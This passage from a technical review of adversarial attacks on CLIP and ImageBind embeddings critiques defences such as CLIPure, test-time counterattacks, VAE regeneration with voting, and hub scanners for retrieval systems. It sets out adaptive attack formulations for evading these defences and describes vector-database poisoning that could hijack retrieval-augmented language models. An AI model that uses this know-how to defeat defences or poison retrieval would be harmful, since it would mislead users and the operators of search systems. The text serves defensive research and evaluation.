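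CLIPure-Cos seemed to double the robustness of FARE without losing clean accuracy, with 14% more computing time. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for CLIP, repeated the 14% figure and said CLIPure-Cos had made such defences much more practical.

### The missing gradient

The detailed results contained a warning sign. On car models, CLIPure-Diff's score rose from 65.9% at a perturbation bound of 2/255 to 66.3% at 4/255, although a larger bound can only help the attacker. The designers first attributed this to randomness.

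They later found the real cause and explain it in an appendix. The attacker was supposed to know the whole defence and compute gradients through it. But each correction step uses a gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which the software supports only if a particular option is switched on. The designers had left it off. This accidentally masked the gradient, so the attack got no information about how the correction would respond to a change in the image.

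The new tests used Square Attack, which needs no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. At 8/255, CLIPure-Cos averaged 3.6% accuracy on the 13 datasets, the same as CLIP with no defence, while CLIPure-Diff averaged 59.9%. Some of this difference may come from CLIPure-Diff's random noise, which makes it hard for an attacker comparing two scores to tell whether the patch or the noise caused the change.

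BPDA, a gradient-based attack, reduced CLIPure-Diff's accuracy to 0.1%. The appendix still ends with the claim that this version is robust, but that can only be true against attackers who have no access to the weights, and CLIP's weights are public.

The new comparison with FARE and TeCoA also looks wrong. The appendix lists an average accuracy of about 3.7% under Square Attack for both encoders, which is the basis for its claim that CLIPure-Diff is more than 15 times as robust. But it also lists a clean accuracy of 73.45% for both, with identical scores on every dataset, while the original tests had 61.1% for FARE and 54.2% for TeCoA. On satellite images, FARE's clean accuracy rises from 18.3% in the original tests to 65.4% in the appendix. The new test probably loaded ordinary CLIP weights in both cases, which would mean its results don't show how robust FARE and TeCoA are.

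### Why CLIPure-Cos leaves the wrong label in place

The designers point out that the gradient of a cosine is always at right angles to the vector, so a huge step swings the embedding from one side of the generic caption to the other. After an even number of steps, the embedding is back near its starting direction, which explains the high clean accuracy.

The update formula also shows why the correction can't work. For directions of length 1, a step gives, before rescaling,

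$$u_{k+1}\propto\big(1-\eta\cos(u_k,b)\big)\,u_k+\eta\,b$$

Each new direction is a mixture of the old one and b. After any number of steps, the result is therefore still a mixture of the original embedding u₀ and the generic caption, and its similarity to a label text t is

$$\cos(u_N,t)=A\cos(u_0,t)+B\cos(b,t)$$

If the embedding starts with a cosine of 0.2 to the generic caption, ten steps of size 30 give A ≈ 0.87 and B ≈ 0.35. The second term doesn't depend on what the image shows, and it is similar for all labels because they share the words "a photo of a". A wrong label that was clearly ahead before the correction therefore keeps about 87% of its lead. Changing the step size only changes how much of the same caption is blended in, so the formula can't recover the label "dog" for an image that CLIP has placed next to "concert".

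The diffusion prior in CLIPure-Diff can push an embedding in any direction, so the method does not have this limitation. In one example from the CLIPure paper, it moved the embedding of an attacked picture of a valley from "stupa" to "mountain" and then to "valley".

### Test-time counterattacks

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, change the pixels instead, using CLIP's own image encoder f. Their method, test-time counterattacks (TTC), starts from an observation they call false stability. They add random noise n to an image and measure how far the embedding moves relative to its length:

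$$\tau=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

Attacked images move unusually little in the embedding space under noise of up to 4/255, but disproportionately far under much stronger noise. Xing and colleagues argue that the attack has already pushed the image along the directions the encoder responds to most, and that random noise has only a tiny component in those directions. This is compatible with the consistency check, which relies on attacked images moving more than clean ones, because blurring or flipping an image changes it far more than faint noise does.

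The defence then works as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and compute τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, stop and classify the noisy image.
3. If τ is lower, treat the image as attacked. Starting from the random noise, search for the perturbation within 4/255 that moves the embedding furthest from where it is now:

$$\delta_{\text{TTC}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\ \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|$$

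4. Average the perturbations from all steps, with more weight on later ones, and classify the image with that average added.

With two search steps, the last perturbation gets 87% of the weight. The threshold of 0.2 is based only on clean images. Raising it to 0.4 increased average accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 39.2% to 44.5%, but lowered clean accuracy from 59.8% to 47.8%, because the defence also counterattacked many clean images.

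The table gives percentages averaged over 16 datasets. TTC used two search steps against attacks at 1/255 and five against attacks at 4/255, so its clean accuracy differs between the two settings.

| System | Clean, first setting | 1/255 | Clean, second setting | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.5 | 2.7 | 61.5 | 0.1 |
| Random noise of 4/255 only | 61.6 | 3.9 | 61.6 | 0.1 |
| Averaging over flips and crops | 61.8 | 33.3 | 61.8 | 7.8 |
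| FARE, trained at 1/255 | 51.0 | 20.0 | 51.0 | 1.5 |
| TTC | 59.8 | 39.2 | 56.0 | 20.6 |

Some datasets lost much more clean accuracy than the average. On ImageNet, it fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five. On pet breeds, five steps lowered it from 87.4% to 64.7%. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which introduces a competing defence, also reports a large loss on ImageNet, from 68.1% to 54.7%. A defender has to choose the number of steps without knowing how strong the attack will be. Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three in that case, although they used five in their own test at 4/255.

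TTC runs the encoder twice on an image that passes the threshold. For an image that doesn't pass, it runs the encoder four times with two search steps or seven times with five, and each step also needs a backward pass to compute the gradient. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) measured about 35 milliseconds per image for TTC and 3.4 for CLIP alone. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) found a smaller gap on different hardware, with averages of 20.7 and 3.6 milliseconds per image. TTC is much faster than diffusion purification of the pixels.

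### How an informed attacker could switch off the counterattack

In all the main tests, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not that the defender would run TTC. This also makes the comparison with FARE unfair, because the attacks on FARE used FARE's own weights and so took the whole defence into account. Xing and colleagues describe an adaptive attack in an appendix. It replaces the defender's search with a single step,

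$$x+\delta_{\text{TTC}}\approx x+n+s\,\nabla_\delta\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\Big|_{\delta=n}$$

where s is the step size, and computes gradients through it. They report no results for this attack.

An attacker may not even need it. The counterattack starts only if τ is below 0.2, so the attacker can look for an image that keeps the wrong label but is less stable under noise:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_n\Big[\cos\big(f(x+\delta+n),\,\theta_{\text{text}}(y)\big)+\lambda\min\big(\tau(x+\delta,n),\,0.2\big)\Big]$$

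Here y is the attacker's text and λ is the weight of the second aim. An image that reaches the threshold receives only random noise, which the table shows stops almost no attacks. If the embedding's length stays the same, τ = 0.2 corresponds to a rotation of about 11.5°. Strong illusions are close enough to their targets to easily allow a rotation of that size.

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* challenges the same assumption. It reports that six recent test-time defences for CLIP fail under basic adaptive attacks, and that all six depend on some measurement to tell attacked images from clean ones. TTC uses τ in the same way. The paper's attack, CLIP-MAD, manipulates such measurements without computing computationally intensive gradients through the full defence, and it markedly reduced accuracy across 13 datasets.

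### Later corrections and their tests

Newer methods mostly try to give the correction a better direction. Su and Balogh object that TTC only pushes the embedding away from its current position, which may not be towards the right label. Their method, ATAC, encodes a flipped copy and four rotated copies of the image and measures how the embeddings shift. The shifts mostly line up for attacked images and scatter for clean ones. If they line up closely enough, ATAC moves the original embedding by seven times the average shift. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* builds another defence on the same pattern. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) keeps TTC's objective but runs the counterattack on several altered views of the image.

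ATAC's results are suspiciously good, since it averaged 80.9% across 13 datasets under attack at 4/255 but only about 60% on clean images. When identifying which of 211 countries or territories a photograph was taken in, it scored 16.5% without an attack and 65.6% with one. As with the projection heads for UniBind, the attack seems to reveal the label, because it pushes the image directly away from the correct text and the defence reverses that push. Su and Balogh acknowledge that ATAC exploits a flaw in untargeted attacks. They report that it still leads when they remove the flaw, but claim only nontrivial robustness against adaptive attacks.

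*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* tested TTC against attacks with different aims, which matters more for illusions. Cross-modal attacks manipulate the match between image and text, targeted attacks push the model towards a chosen wrong label, and label-free attacks need no labels. The table shows percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. CSR is the defence the study introduces.

| System | Clean | Cross-modal | Targeted | Label-free |
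|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 48.0 | 45.9 | 46.3 | 46.0 |
| TTC | 40.9 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| CSR | 62.5 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 47.6 |

TTC did somewhat better under a plain targeted attack with projected gradient descent, keeping 25.4%. FARE lost only about two points, far less than in any test at this bound that attacked its own weights, so the attacker probably built the images on ordinary CLIP and ignored every defence. If so, TTC failed here against oblivious attacks, and CSR's lead is weak evidence of how it would perform against an informed attacker.

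*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that corrections of a fixed size also lose their effect as the perturbation bound grows. With averaging over altered copies, accuracy fell below 10% at a bound of 4/255 and almost to zero at 16/255, the usual bound for illusions.

### Would an illusion look unlikely?

CLIPure assumes that an attacked embedding lies in an unlikely part of the space and that the correction can move it back. This may hold for an attack designed only to move an image away from its correct label, with no particular target, but an illusion ends up next to a real caption. No known study has measured the likelihood of illusions or run CLIPure or TTC on them, so what follows is a hypothesis.

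Likelihood as CLIPure-Cos defines it would probably favour the illusion. In ImageBind, illusions at 4/255 had an average cosine of 0.868 with their target text. Suppose the target and the generic caption have a cosine of 0.5, which is plausible for texts that share most of their words, and the rest of the illusion's embedding is unrelated to either. The illusion then has a cosine of about

$$0.868\times0.5\approx0.43$$

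with the generic caption. An ordinary photograph has only 0.288 with its own label. By this measure the illusion is the more likely of the two, and raising the likelihood gives it no reason to move away from its target.

A diffusion prior might detect such an illusion because it models the distribution of image embeddings, which CLIP places in a separate cluster from text embeddings. The strongest illusions lie closer to a text than any ordinary photograph does. CLIPure also reports that an attacked image had abnormally high similarity to its top-ranked wrong labels, and suggests using this for detection.

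But the attacker can stop earlier, because much weaker illusions also fool zero-shot classification. The attacker could also target the embedding of a real photograph of a concert instead of the text "concert". As with UniBind's projection heads, no correction could then distinguish the adversarial picture from the real photograph using only their embeddings, and a likelihood threshold that rejected one would also reject the other.

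TTC can still tell them apart in principle, because it uses the pixels, and the altered dog photograph may respond differently to noise. Xing and colleagues measured τ only for attacks that raise the classification loss, so it is unknown whether illusions are falsely stable. Even if they are, the counterattack would have to bring the image back to "dog", but its objective only rewards distance from "concert".

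## 2025–2026: Regenerating an input several times and voting on the result

In *Breaking the Illusion* (November 2025), Fatemeh Akbarian and colleagues describe a defence they built specifically to undo illusions. It makes ten new versions of the input, runs the whole task on each and returns the most common answer, whereas CLIPure and TTC correct the input once and pass on a single result. In their main test, the attacker's label disappeared, and the true label returned about as often as it appears for unattacked photographs. But much simpler changes to the image also removed the attacker's label, and about half of the recovery came from the vote.

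### How the defence works

The defence can redraw the image with any of three kinds of pretrained model: a plain autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (VAE) or a diffusion model. A VAE has two networks. The first compresses the image into a set of ranges, one for each number in a compressed description, and the system draws each number at random from its range of likely values. The second rebuilds an image from these numbers, so each pass redraws the fine detail and produces a slightly different image.

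For an input x̃, which an attacker may have altered, the defence takes three steps:

1. Draw N versions of the input, x̂ᵢ = G(x̃, eᵢ), where G is the generative model and eᵢ is fresh random noise. Akbarian and colleagues use N = 10, because accuracy hardly improved with more.
2. Encode each version and run the task on it, which gives the answers y₁ to y₁₀.
3. Return the answer that occurs most often.

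The defence requires no training of the encoder or the generative model, but it assumes that an attacker can't build one perturbation that both survives the generative model and fools the encoder. Zhang and colleagues had pointed out the same assumption in Defense-GAN.

### Results on ImageBind

Akbarian and colleagues used the altered photographs that Zhang and colleagues published with their study of illusions. ImageBind encoded each photograph, BindDiffusion generated a new picture from the embedding, and a separate classifier labelled that picture. The original set has 100 photographs, so one percentage point in the table is probably one photograph. The last two columns give average cosine similarities for attacked photographs after each treatment.

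| Treatment | Clean: true label | Attacked: true label | Attacked: attacker's label | Similarity to clean photograph | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0% | 62% | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| JPEG compression | 37% | 25% | 0% | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Gaussian blur | 29% | 26% | 0% | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Rotation, shift or scaling | 36% | 32% | 0% | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Colour change | 35% | 12% | 1% | 0.60 | 0.22 |
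| Horizontal flip | 45% | 17% | 0% | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Change of perspective | 26% | 25% | 0% | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Autoencoder, one pass | 18% | 18% | 0% | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Diffusion model, one pass | 39% | 25% | 0% | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| VAE, one pass | 43% | 22% | 0% | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Diffusion model, vote of ten | 45% | 34% | 0% | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| VAE, vote of ten | 46% | 43% | 0% | 0.82 | 0.12 |

Flipping the photograph removed the attacker's label from every illusion, as did every other treatment except the colour change, which let one illusion through. These illusions were built against the encoder alone, so the result is little evidence of how the treatments would perform against an attacker who expects one. They were also weaker than the strongest known illusions, with an average similarity of 0.72 to their targets, while Zhang and colleagues reached 0.955 at a perturbation bound of 16/255. Zero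 successes in 100 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%.

The treatments differ much more clearly in how often they recover the true label. The VAE with a vote recovered it for 43% of attacked photographs. Akbarian and colleagues compare this with 42% for clean photographs in the undefended system and conclude that the defence can surpass normal performance, but only the attacked photographs had a vote in that comparison. When both use a vote, the attack still lowers accuracy from 46% to 43%. The rise from 42% to 46% on clean photographs is four images, and a horizontal flip alone achieved 45%, so chance could explain the rise.

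According to the study's introduction, the defence also raises the cosine similarity between attacked photographs and their correct text labels from 0.11 to 0.82. But these numbers must be similarities to the embedding of the clean photograph, because the column that reports them gives untouched photographs a value of exactly 1. In ImageBind, the average similarity between a photograph and its text label is 0.29, and no photograph comes near 0.82.

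A similarity of 0.82 to the clean photograph corresponds to an angle of about 35°, so a considerable shift remains. Little of it is towards the attacker's target. Similarity to the target was 0.12 for defended illusions and 0.08 for defended clean photographs, a difference of about 2° in angle. The remaining shift might still make a search engine rank the defended photograph lower than the original for relevant queries. The study describes the defence as independent of task and model, but it tests only the ImageBind encoder and reports no results for search or zero-shot classification.

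### What the vote adds

One pass through the VAE recovered the true label for 22% of attacked photographs, fewer than JPEG compression (25%) or a random rotation, shift or scaling (32%). The vote raised the VAE's figure to 43%, but the average similarities stayed the same to two decimals, so voting recovered more labels without moving the embeddings closer to the clean ones.

Part of the reason may lie in BindDiffusion, which starts each picture from random noise and often fails even on clean photographs. If a defended embedding produces the true label in 22% of pictures, the chance that at least two pictures out of ten show it is

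$$1-0.78^{10}-10\times0.22\times0.78^{9}\approx 0.68$$

Two votes are enough to win if the other eight pictures all show different things. So a label that appears in only a fifth of the pictures can win much more than a fifth of the time if the wrong labels vary. The actual gain was smaller, presumably because some photographs almost never produce the true label and others repeatedly produce the same wrong one.

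The random draws from the VAE may contribute very little. Akbarian and colleagues don't name their models or give the amount of noise, but the parameter counts (about 84 million for the VAE and 860 million for the diffusion model) match two components of the first version of Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder samples from very narrow distributions, so ten draws look almost identical. If the defence used that model without extra noise, the vote mainly averaged out the randomness of BindDiffusion.

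Two easy controls would have settled this. One is to regenerate the photograph once, generate ten pictures from that single embedding and vote on those. The other is to vote on repeated runs of the simple treatments too. A random rotation, shift or scaling suits voting well because it gives a different copy each time, and before any voting it scored ten points higher than the VAE. Akbarian and colleagues instead compare their ten-vote result with one run of each simple treatment, and present the rise from 32% to 43% as an improvement on the best earlier defence. The system as a whole did improve, but the comparison does not show that a VAE works better than a random shift. Zhang and colleagues had also proposed most of these treatments only as ways to make copies for a consistency check. JPEG compression was the only one they proposed as a filter.

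In a second test, the system described each photograph in text instead of generating a picture, and a language model for comparing sentences measured how close each description was to the true label and to the attacker's. Descriptions of defended illusions were almost as close to the true label as those of clean photographs, and far from the attacker's label. The number of samples made no significant difference in this test, and Akbarian and colleagues conclude that one is enough. This fits the idea that voting mostly compensates for an unreliable picture generator.

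The VAE has a clearer advantage on clean photographs. The embeddings of clean photographs and their VAE versions had an average similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.77 for blurring and 0.84 for a random rotation, shift or scaling. For JPEG compression, the main study gives 0.91 and its supplement gives 0.85, with no explanation of the difference. If the higher figure is correct, JPEG comes close to the VAE with a fraction of the computation.

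The supplement also compares each attacked photograph with its own VAE version, and the average similarity drops to 0.15. The standard deviations are 0.02 for clean photographs and 0.05 for illusions, so the two groups are very far apart. A defender could use this gap as a consistency check by regenerating each photograph once and sending only suspicious ones to the vote, which takes more computation, but the study does not try this. JPEG-resistant illusions considerably narrowed a similar gap in the earlier consistency check, so an attacker who knew the VAE might be able to narrow this one too.

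### When a majority helps the attacker

Akbarian and colleagues support the vote with a formula. If an illusion survives one regeneration with probability η, the chance that it wins more than half of N votes is

$$\sum_{k=\lfloor N/2\rfloor+1}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\,\eta^{k}(1-\eta)^{N-k}$$

For N = 10, this gives about 0.015% when η = 0.1 and 97% when η = 0.8. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it protects only if a single regeneration already defeats the attack more often than not.

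The formula also assumes that the attacker needs more than half of the votes, but the defence returns the most frequent label, which can win with fewer. With η = 0.3, the formula gives the attacker a 4.7% chance of winning. However, the attacker's label gets at least three of the ten votes 62% of the time, and three are enough if no other label gets more than two. The formula treats the draws as independent, with the same η for each. If one illusion in ten survives every regeneration and the others never do, the average η is again 0.1, but the attacker wins 10% of the time however many votes the defender takes. This case is more likely than independent draws if the ten draws are almost identical.

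A vote can support a mathematical guarantee if the defender adds random noise to the image itself before cleaning it. Choi and colleagues describe a denoise-and-classify method of this general kind for CLIP in *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The method uses a text-to-image model and needs no training data, and they report higher provable robustness in zero-shot classification with no loss of accuracy. The VAE defence offers no such guarantee because it adds noise after the first network has compressed the attacked image, when a small change to the pixels may already have become a large change in the compressed description.

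Ten votes would be too few in any case. Even if all ten agree, the defender can be 95% confident only that the label would win at least 74% of an unlimited number of votes. For Gaussian noise of size σ, the standard result then guarantees that the label stays the same for changes up to a Euclidean distance of about 0.65σ. At the noise levels diffusion purifiers use, that distance is far too small to cover a change of 2/255 in every pixel value.

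### An attack through the VAE

Akbarian and colleagues also tested an attacker who has a copy of the VAE and optimises the perturbation through the VAE and ImageBind together. They counted an attack as successful if the similarity to the target reached 0.8. To choose this threshold, they ran the ordinary attack on the undefended system and recorded the similarity at which the generated picture first received the attacker's label. These values averaged 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and about 98% of them were below 0.8.

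This threshold favours the defence, although they call it conservative. An attack that stopped at 0.7 would count as a failure, even though most attacks on the undefended system had needed less. The choice made little difference, because attacks without the VAE generally passed 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps, while attacks through the VAE all failed within the 3,000-step limit, and most ended below 0.19.

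A similarity of 0.19 is well below what a generated picture needs, and is probably also too low to succeed in most zero-shot classifications, which are easier to fool. In the earlier tests, ordinary illusions averaged 0.17 after JPEG compression, and 5% of them received the attacker's label. The margin is narrow, though, because illusions averaging 0.26 succeeded 98% of the time when the attacker had optimised them for classification.

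Taken at face value, the VAE is far harder to attack than JPEG compression. When Zhang and colleagues optimised through JPEG, they reached a similarity of 0.40 to the target on ImageBind after only 200 steps. The attack on the VAE ran for fifteen times as many steps and ended at less than half that similarity. It would be surprising if the VAE were that much harder to attack, because both defences reduced the similarity to 0.12 against illusions made for the bare encoder, and because a VAE contains no rounding and its gradients are available directly. Too few steps can hardly be the reason, since Zhang and colleagues note in their replication instructions that fewer than 50 are enough to fool most undefended models.

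Akbarian and colleagues explain that the VAE "disrupts the gradient flow" and restricts the attack to images that the VAE can generate. The restriction gives real protection if such images can't carry an effective perturbation, but disrupting the gradient flow is gradient masking. Akbarian and colleagues also mention that MagNet, an earlier autoencoder defence, remained vulnerable to attackers with full knowledge of it.

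The random draws are another possible cause. An attacker should use EOT here, which averages gradients over several draws, but neither the study nor its supplement mentions doing this. If each step used a single fresh, very noisy draw, successive steps could partly cancel each other. If the draws are almost identical, averaging would change little and the cause must be something else, perhaps a step size that suited the bare encoder but not the longer chain of networks.

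Several simple experiments could tell masking from real robustness:

- Lift the perturbation bound. An attack without limits should always succeed, so if the optimisation still ends near 0.19, it isn't working.
- Switch off the randomness while building the attack by using the middle of each range in place of a random draw, then test the finished image against the real defence.
- Use a query attack, which needs no gradient. Against bare ImageBind, Zhang and colleagues needed about 19,000 queries per image on average to reach a similarity of 0.26. If the same method gets further through the VAE than the gradient attack did, the gradients were misleading.
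- Attack the first network of the VAE alone. If μ(x) stands for the middle values it assigns to an image x, and x′ is an ordinary photograph of a concert, the attacker minimises

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\mu(x+\delta)-\mu(x')\|^2$$

If this succeeds, the VAE itself regenerates the dog as a concert in almost all ten versions, and the vote returns the wrong answer. It is an open question whether a perturbation of 16/255 can do this to the VAE in this defence.

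The adaptive test also covers only the VAE, not the diffusion model or the plain autoencoder. The results include only similarities and step counts, not how often images built against the VAE regained their true label or what label the vote would have given them.

Akbarian and colleagues describe their evaluation as a "black-box setting" in which the attacker cannot optimise through the generative model. This is accurate for their main results, including the 0% and the 43%, but not for the test with a copy of the VAE. It is also a weak threat model for this defence, because one of the stated advantages is that defenders can use publicly available generative models unchanged, and attackers can download the same models.

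### The cost of ten runs

Akbarian and colleagues report that the VAE takes 0.3 seconds and the rest of the system, which encodes the photograph, generates a picture and classifies it, takes 18.28 seconds. They conclude that the defence adds less than 2% to the total time. That figure includes the regeneration but not the vote, which requires running the rest of the system ten times.

The study does not specify whether the 18.28 seconds cover one run or all ten. One run seems more likely. Zhang and colleagues put their own test with BindDiffusion at 1.5 hours of computing. If nearly all of that went into generating two pictures for each of 100 photographs, one picture took about 27 seconds. The supplement also gives the computation of the undefended system as 155.6 trillion operations "for one image". If 18.28 seconds is the time for one run and 0.3 seconds the time for one draw, the defended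 system needs

$$10\times(18.28+0.3)\approx186\text{ seconds}$$

where the undefended one needs 18.28. If the 18.28 seconds already include all ten runs, an undefended run takes only about 1.8 seconds, and the defended system still takes about ten times as long. The true overhead is therefore roughly 900% on either reading. A service with enough processors could run the ten versions side by side and spare the user most of the wait, but it would still pay for all the computation.

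The reported time for the diffusion model is also doubtful. It is 0.11 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is about a third of the time for the VAE. But according to the supplement, the diffusion model needs 33.9 trillion operations and the VAE 3.57 trillion, so the diffusion model should take several times longer. One pass adds 2.3% to the operations of a single undefended run with the VAE and 21.8% with the diffusion model. The figure of less than 2% therefore doesn't fit the diffusion model, even without the vote.

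A search engine never generates images, and encoding one with CLIP takes a few milliseconds on a fast processor, so the VAE's 0.3 seconds would make up nearly all of the processing time. If 0.3 seconds is the time for one draw, ten draws for each of a million images would take about 35 days on one processor. One draw per image would take about three and a half days, which is faster than DiffCAP but much slower than JPEG compression.

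Such an engine would also have no obvious answer to vote on when it adds an image to its gallery, because at that point there is no query, only an embedding. The engine could store all ten embeddings and take a vote among them on every later search, which would multiply storage and search time by ten. It could instead store their average, but that would keep any part of the attacker's shift that the ten versions share. Akbarian and colleagues mention retrieval as a possible use of their defence but tested neither arrangement.

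## 2024–2026: Filtering, scanning and admission checks against hubs

A universal hub must lie near many queries, so a search engine can look for one by counting how often each stored item appears in its results. Since 2024, researchers have had little success using input filters against hubs, and more success with several kinds of counting. Counting reliably finds universal hubs, at least when the attacker doesn't account for this check. Researchers disagree about whether it also finds hubs aimed at a single subject.

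### Input filters

Zhang and colleagues applied the six alterations from the consistency check against illusions, such as JPEG compression and blurring, to image search. The alterations lowered clean R@1 on MS COCO by "an average of 14.1%" across four encoders, which averaged 36.0% without a filter. The researchers don't say whether they mean percentage points or a relative loss, but points seem more likely because the same study describes a fall from 28.6% to 22.9% as a decrease of 5.7%. A loss of 14.1 points would leave R@1 at about 22%, so the search engine would lose almost two in five of its correct first results. A relative loss would leave R@1 at about 31%.

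The filters do weaken hubs. When Zhang and colleagues included the filters' alterations while building a hub for ImageBind, it ranked first for 24.6% of captions, compared with 85.1% for an ordinary hub without a filter. That is still 6,150 of 25,000 captions, about 60 times as many as the strongest natural hub reached. They leave further contests between defenders and adaptive attackers to later work, so a more patient attacker might do better. They also don't report R@10 for these hubs, which matters because an advertiser may be satisfied with a place among the first ten images.

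### Querybank normalisation

Querybank normalisation corrects the search scores instead of the image. The engine keeps a bank of typical queries and records each item's similarities p₁, …, p_K to its K closest bank queries. If an item that has ranked first for a bank query also ranks first for a new query, the engine replaces its similarity s to the new query with exp(βs) / Σₖ exp(βpₖ), where β sets the strength of the correction. An item close to many typical queries has a large denominator and drops in the ranking. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this cut the R@1 of universal hubs from 85.1% to 0% and raised clean R@1 slightly, from 48.4% to 49.9%. It did little against concept-specific hubs, which lie far from most of the bank. Hubs aimed at a cluster of similar captions still ranked first for 95.3% of those captions, and hubs aimed at captions containing a chosen word ranked first for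 22.9%, down from 28.6%. None of these hubs was designed to evade the correction. The engine also has to update its records for every new item, or leave a gap in protection until the next update. A faster version that uses only part of the bank let universal hubs back into the top ten for 45.2% of captions.

### How Cisco's scanner works

In February 2026, Habler, Narajala and colleagues at Cisco and Tel Aviv University released an open-source scanner that looks for hubs in a stored collection (*Adversarial Hubness Detector*, 2026). They designed it mainly for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using documents that a search engine finds. In their tests, the scanner ran 10,000 sample queries and recorded the 20 nearest items for each. Each appearance adds more to an item's score if the item ranks high or closely matches the query.

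The scanner then measures how far each item's total h_i lies from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation (MAD). The usual form of this score is

$$z_i=\frac{h_i-\mathrm{median}(h)}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}=\mathrm{median}_j\,|h_j-\mathrm{median}(h)|$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. If five items have totals of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 2,000, the median is 40 and the MAD is 5, so the last item scores 1,960/7.4, or about 264. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation it would score only 2.0, because the hub inflates both.

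Four further checks add to this score:

- Cluster spread sorts the queries into C groups by meaning and computes how evenly an item's hits fall across them. If p_c is the share of hits from group c, the spread is −Σ p_c log p_c / log C, which runs from 0 (one group) to 1 (all groups equally). Universal hubs averaged 0.92 and hubs aimed at one domain 0.06.
- Stability adds a little random noise to the queries and counts the hits again. An item in a central position keeps most of its hits.
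- The domain check repeats the count within each subject area, to find items that are ordinary overall but dominate one subject.
- The modality check counts hits in which the query and the item are of different kinds, such as a text query and an image.

The scanner adds up the results with weights of 1.0 for the main score, 0.5 each for domain and modality, 0.3 for spread and 0.2 for stability.

Some of these checks contribute less than they appear to. In an engine that only finds images for text queries, every hit is cross-modal, so the modality check repeats the main count. The stability check gives stable items a higher score, yet Habler and colleagues credit it with exposing "brittle" hubs. These hubs were made by averaging stored embeddings, and their hits changed by up to 68% under strong noise. To catch them, a defender would also have to treat unusually low stability as suspicious.

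### What an alert budget means for a large collection

Habler and colleagues planted ten universal hubs among about 5,000 images and had the scanner flag a fixed share of the gallery. When it flagged 0.2%, or ten images, it found nine of the ten hubs. At 0.4%, it found all ten but also flagged ten harmless images. The results were the same for MS COCO and for Food-101, a set of food photographs. On Food-101, the main score alone found only eight hubs with ten alerts, and adding cluster spread raised that to nine.

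On a million items, the same budgets mean

$$0.002\times1{,}000{,}000=2{,}000\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.004\times1{,}000{,}000=4{,}000$$

alerts. If ten of the million items are hubs, at least 1,990 of the 2,000 alerts are false, and the precision of 90% in the small test drops to 0.5% at best. At 30 seconds per alert, a reviewer would need about 17 hours for the smaller list and 33 for the larger.

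A fixed score threshold could shorten the list. Habler and colleagues scanned a million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text, without planting any hubs. Even the 2,000 highest-scoring passages stayed below 10, while the hubs in the earlier tests had scored 13 to 17. They suggest investigating anything above 10, which would have raised no false alarms in this scan. But those hub scores come from collections of about 5,000 items, and the scale of the scores changes with collection size. The 10,000 queries produce 200,000 places in the results, which is an average of 40 per item in a gallery of 5,000 but leaves at least 80% of the items in a collection of a million with none. The median and the MAD are then both zero, and the formula above divides by zero. The scanner needs a minimum denominator or many more queries, and Habler and colleagues don't describe how they solved this.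 A convincing test of the threshold would require planting hubs in the million passages.

Habler and colleagues also optimised the planted hubs directly as vectors, with no image behind them and no attempt to evade the scanner. They say that attackers who know the checks remain an open problem. In Cisco's announcement, *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised*, Chang, Habler and Narajala recommend scanning each flagged document for malicious content. That helps with hidden instructions to a language model, but the only malicious thing about an altered advertisement may be its position in the embedding space.

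### The black-hole attack and the choice of test queries

A count depends on which queries the defender uses for it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, show how badly a poor choice can fail. Their black-hole attack inserts vectors at the centres of clusters of stored text embeddings. The centre is almost empty in real collections, yet it is closer to most items than they are to each other. If the embeddings are independent draws x_i with covariance Σ, and c is their centre, then

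$$\mathbb{E}\|x_i-x_j\|^2=2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma),\qquad \mathbb{E}\|x_i-c\|^2\approx\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$$

so the centre is only about 0.71 times as far from a typical item as another typical item is. In many dimensions, distances vary little around these averages, and a vector at the centre can be the nearest neighbour of almost everything. One centre works poorly for a large, varied collection, so Li and colleagues used more than 3,000 clusters. With malicious vectors equal to 1% of the collection, at least one appeared in the top ten for up to 94.4% of queries.

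The attacker here has to write vectors into the database, for example by publishing a dataset with ready-made embeddings, because someone who can only upload an image can't choose its vector freely. Still, image hubs come fairly close to the centre of the caption embeddings. Those of Zhang and colleagues had an average cosine of 0.392 with the captions, compared with 0.454 for the exact centre, so their cosine with the centre was 0.392/0.454, or about 0.86.

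Li and colleagues tested four defences on three text collections. The table gives the percentage of top-ten places held by malicious vectors and the search recall at 10, also as a percentage. Z-score normalisation (ZN), centred normalisation (CL2) and noHub are older methods for reducing natural hubness. CL2 subtracts the average embedding from each vector and rescales it to length 1, so being near the centre is no longer an advantage.

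| Defence | HotpotQA: malicious | HotpotQA: recall | MSMARCO: malicious | MSMARCO: recall | NQ: malicious | NQ: recall |
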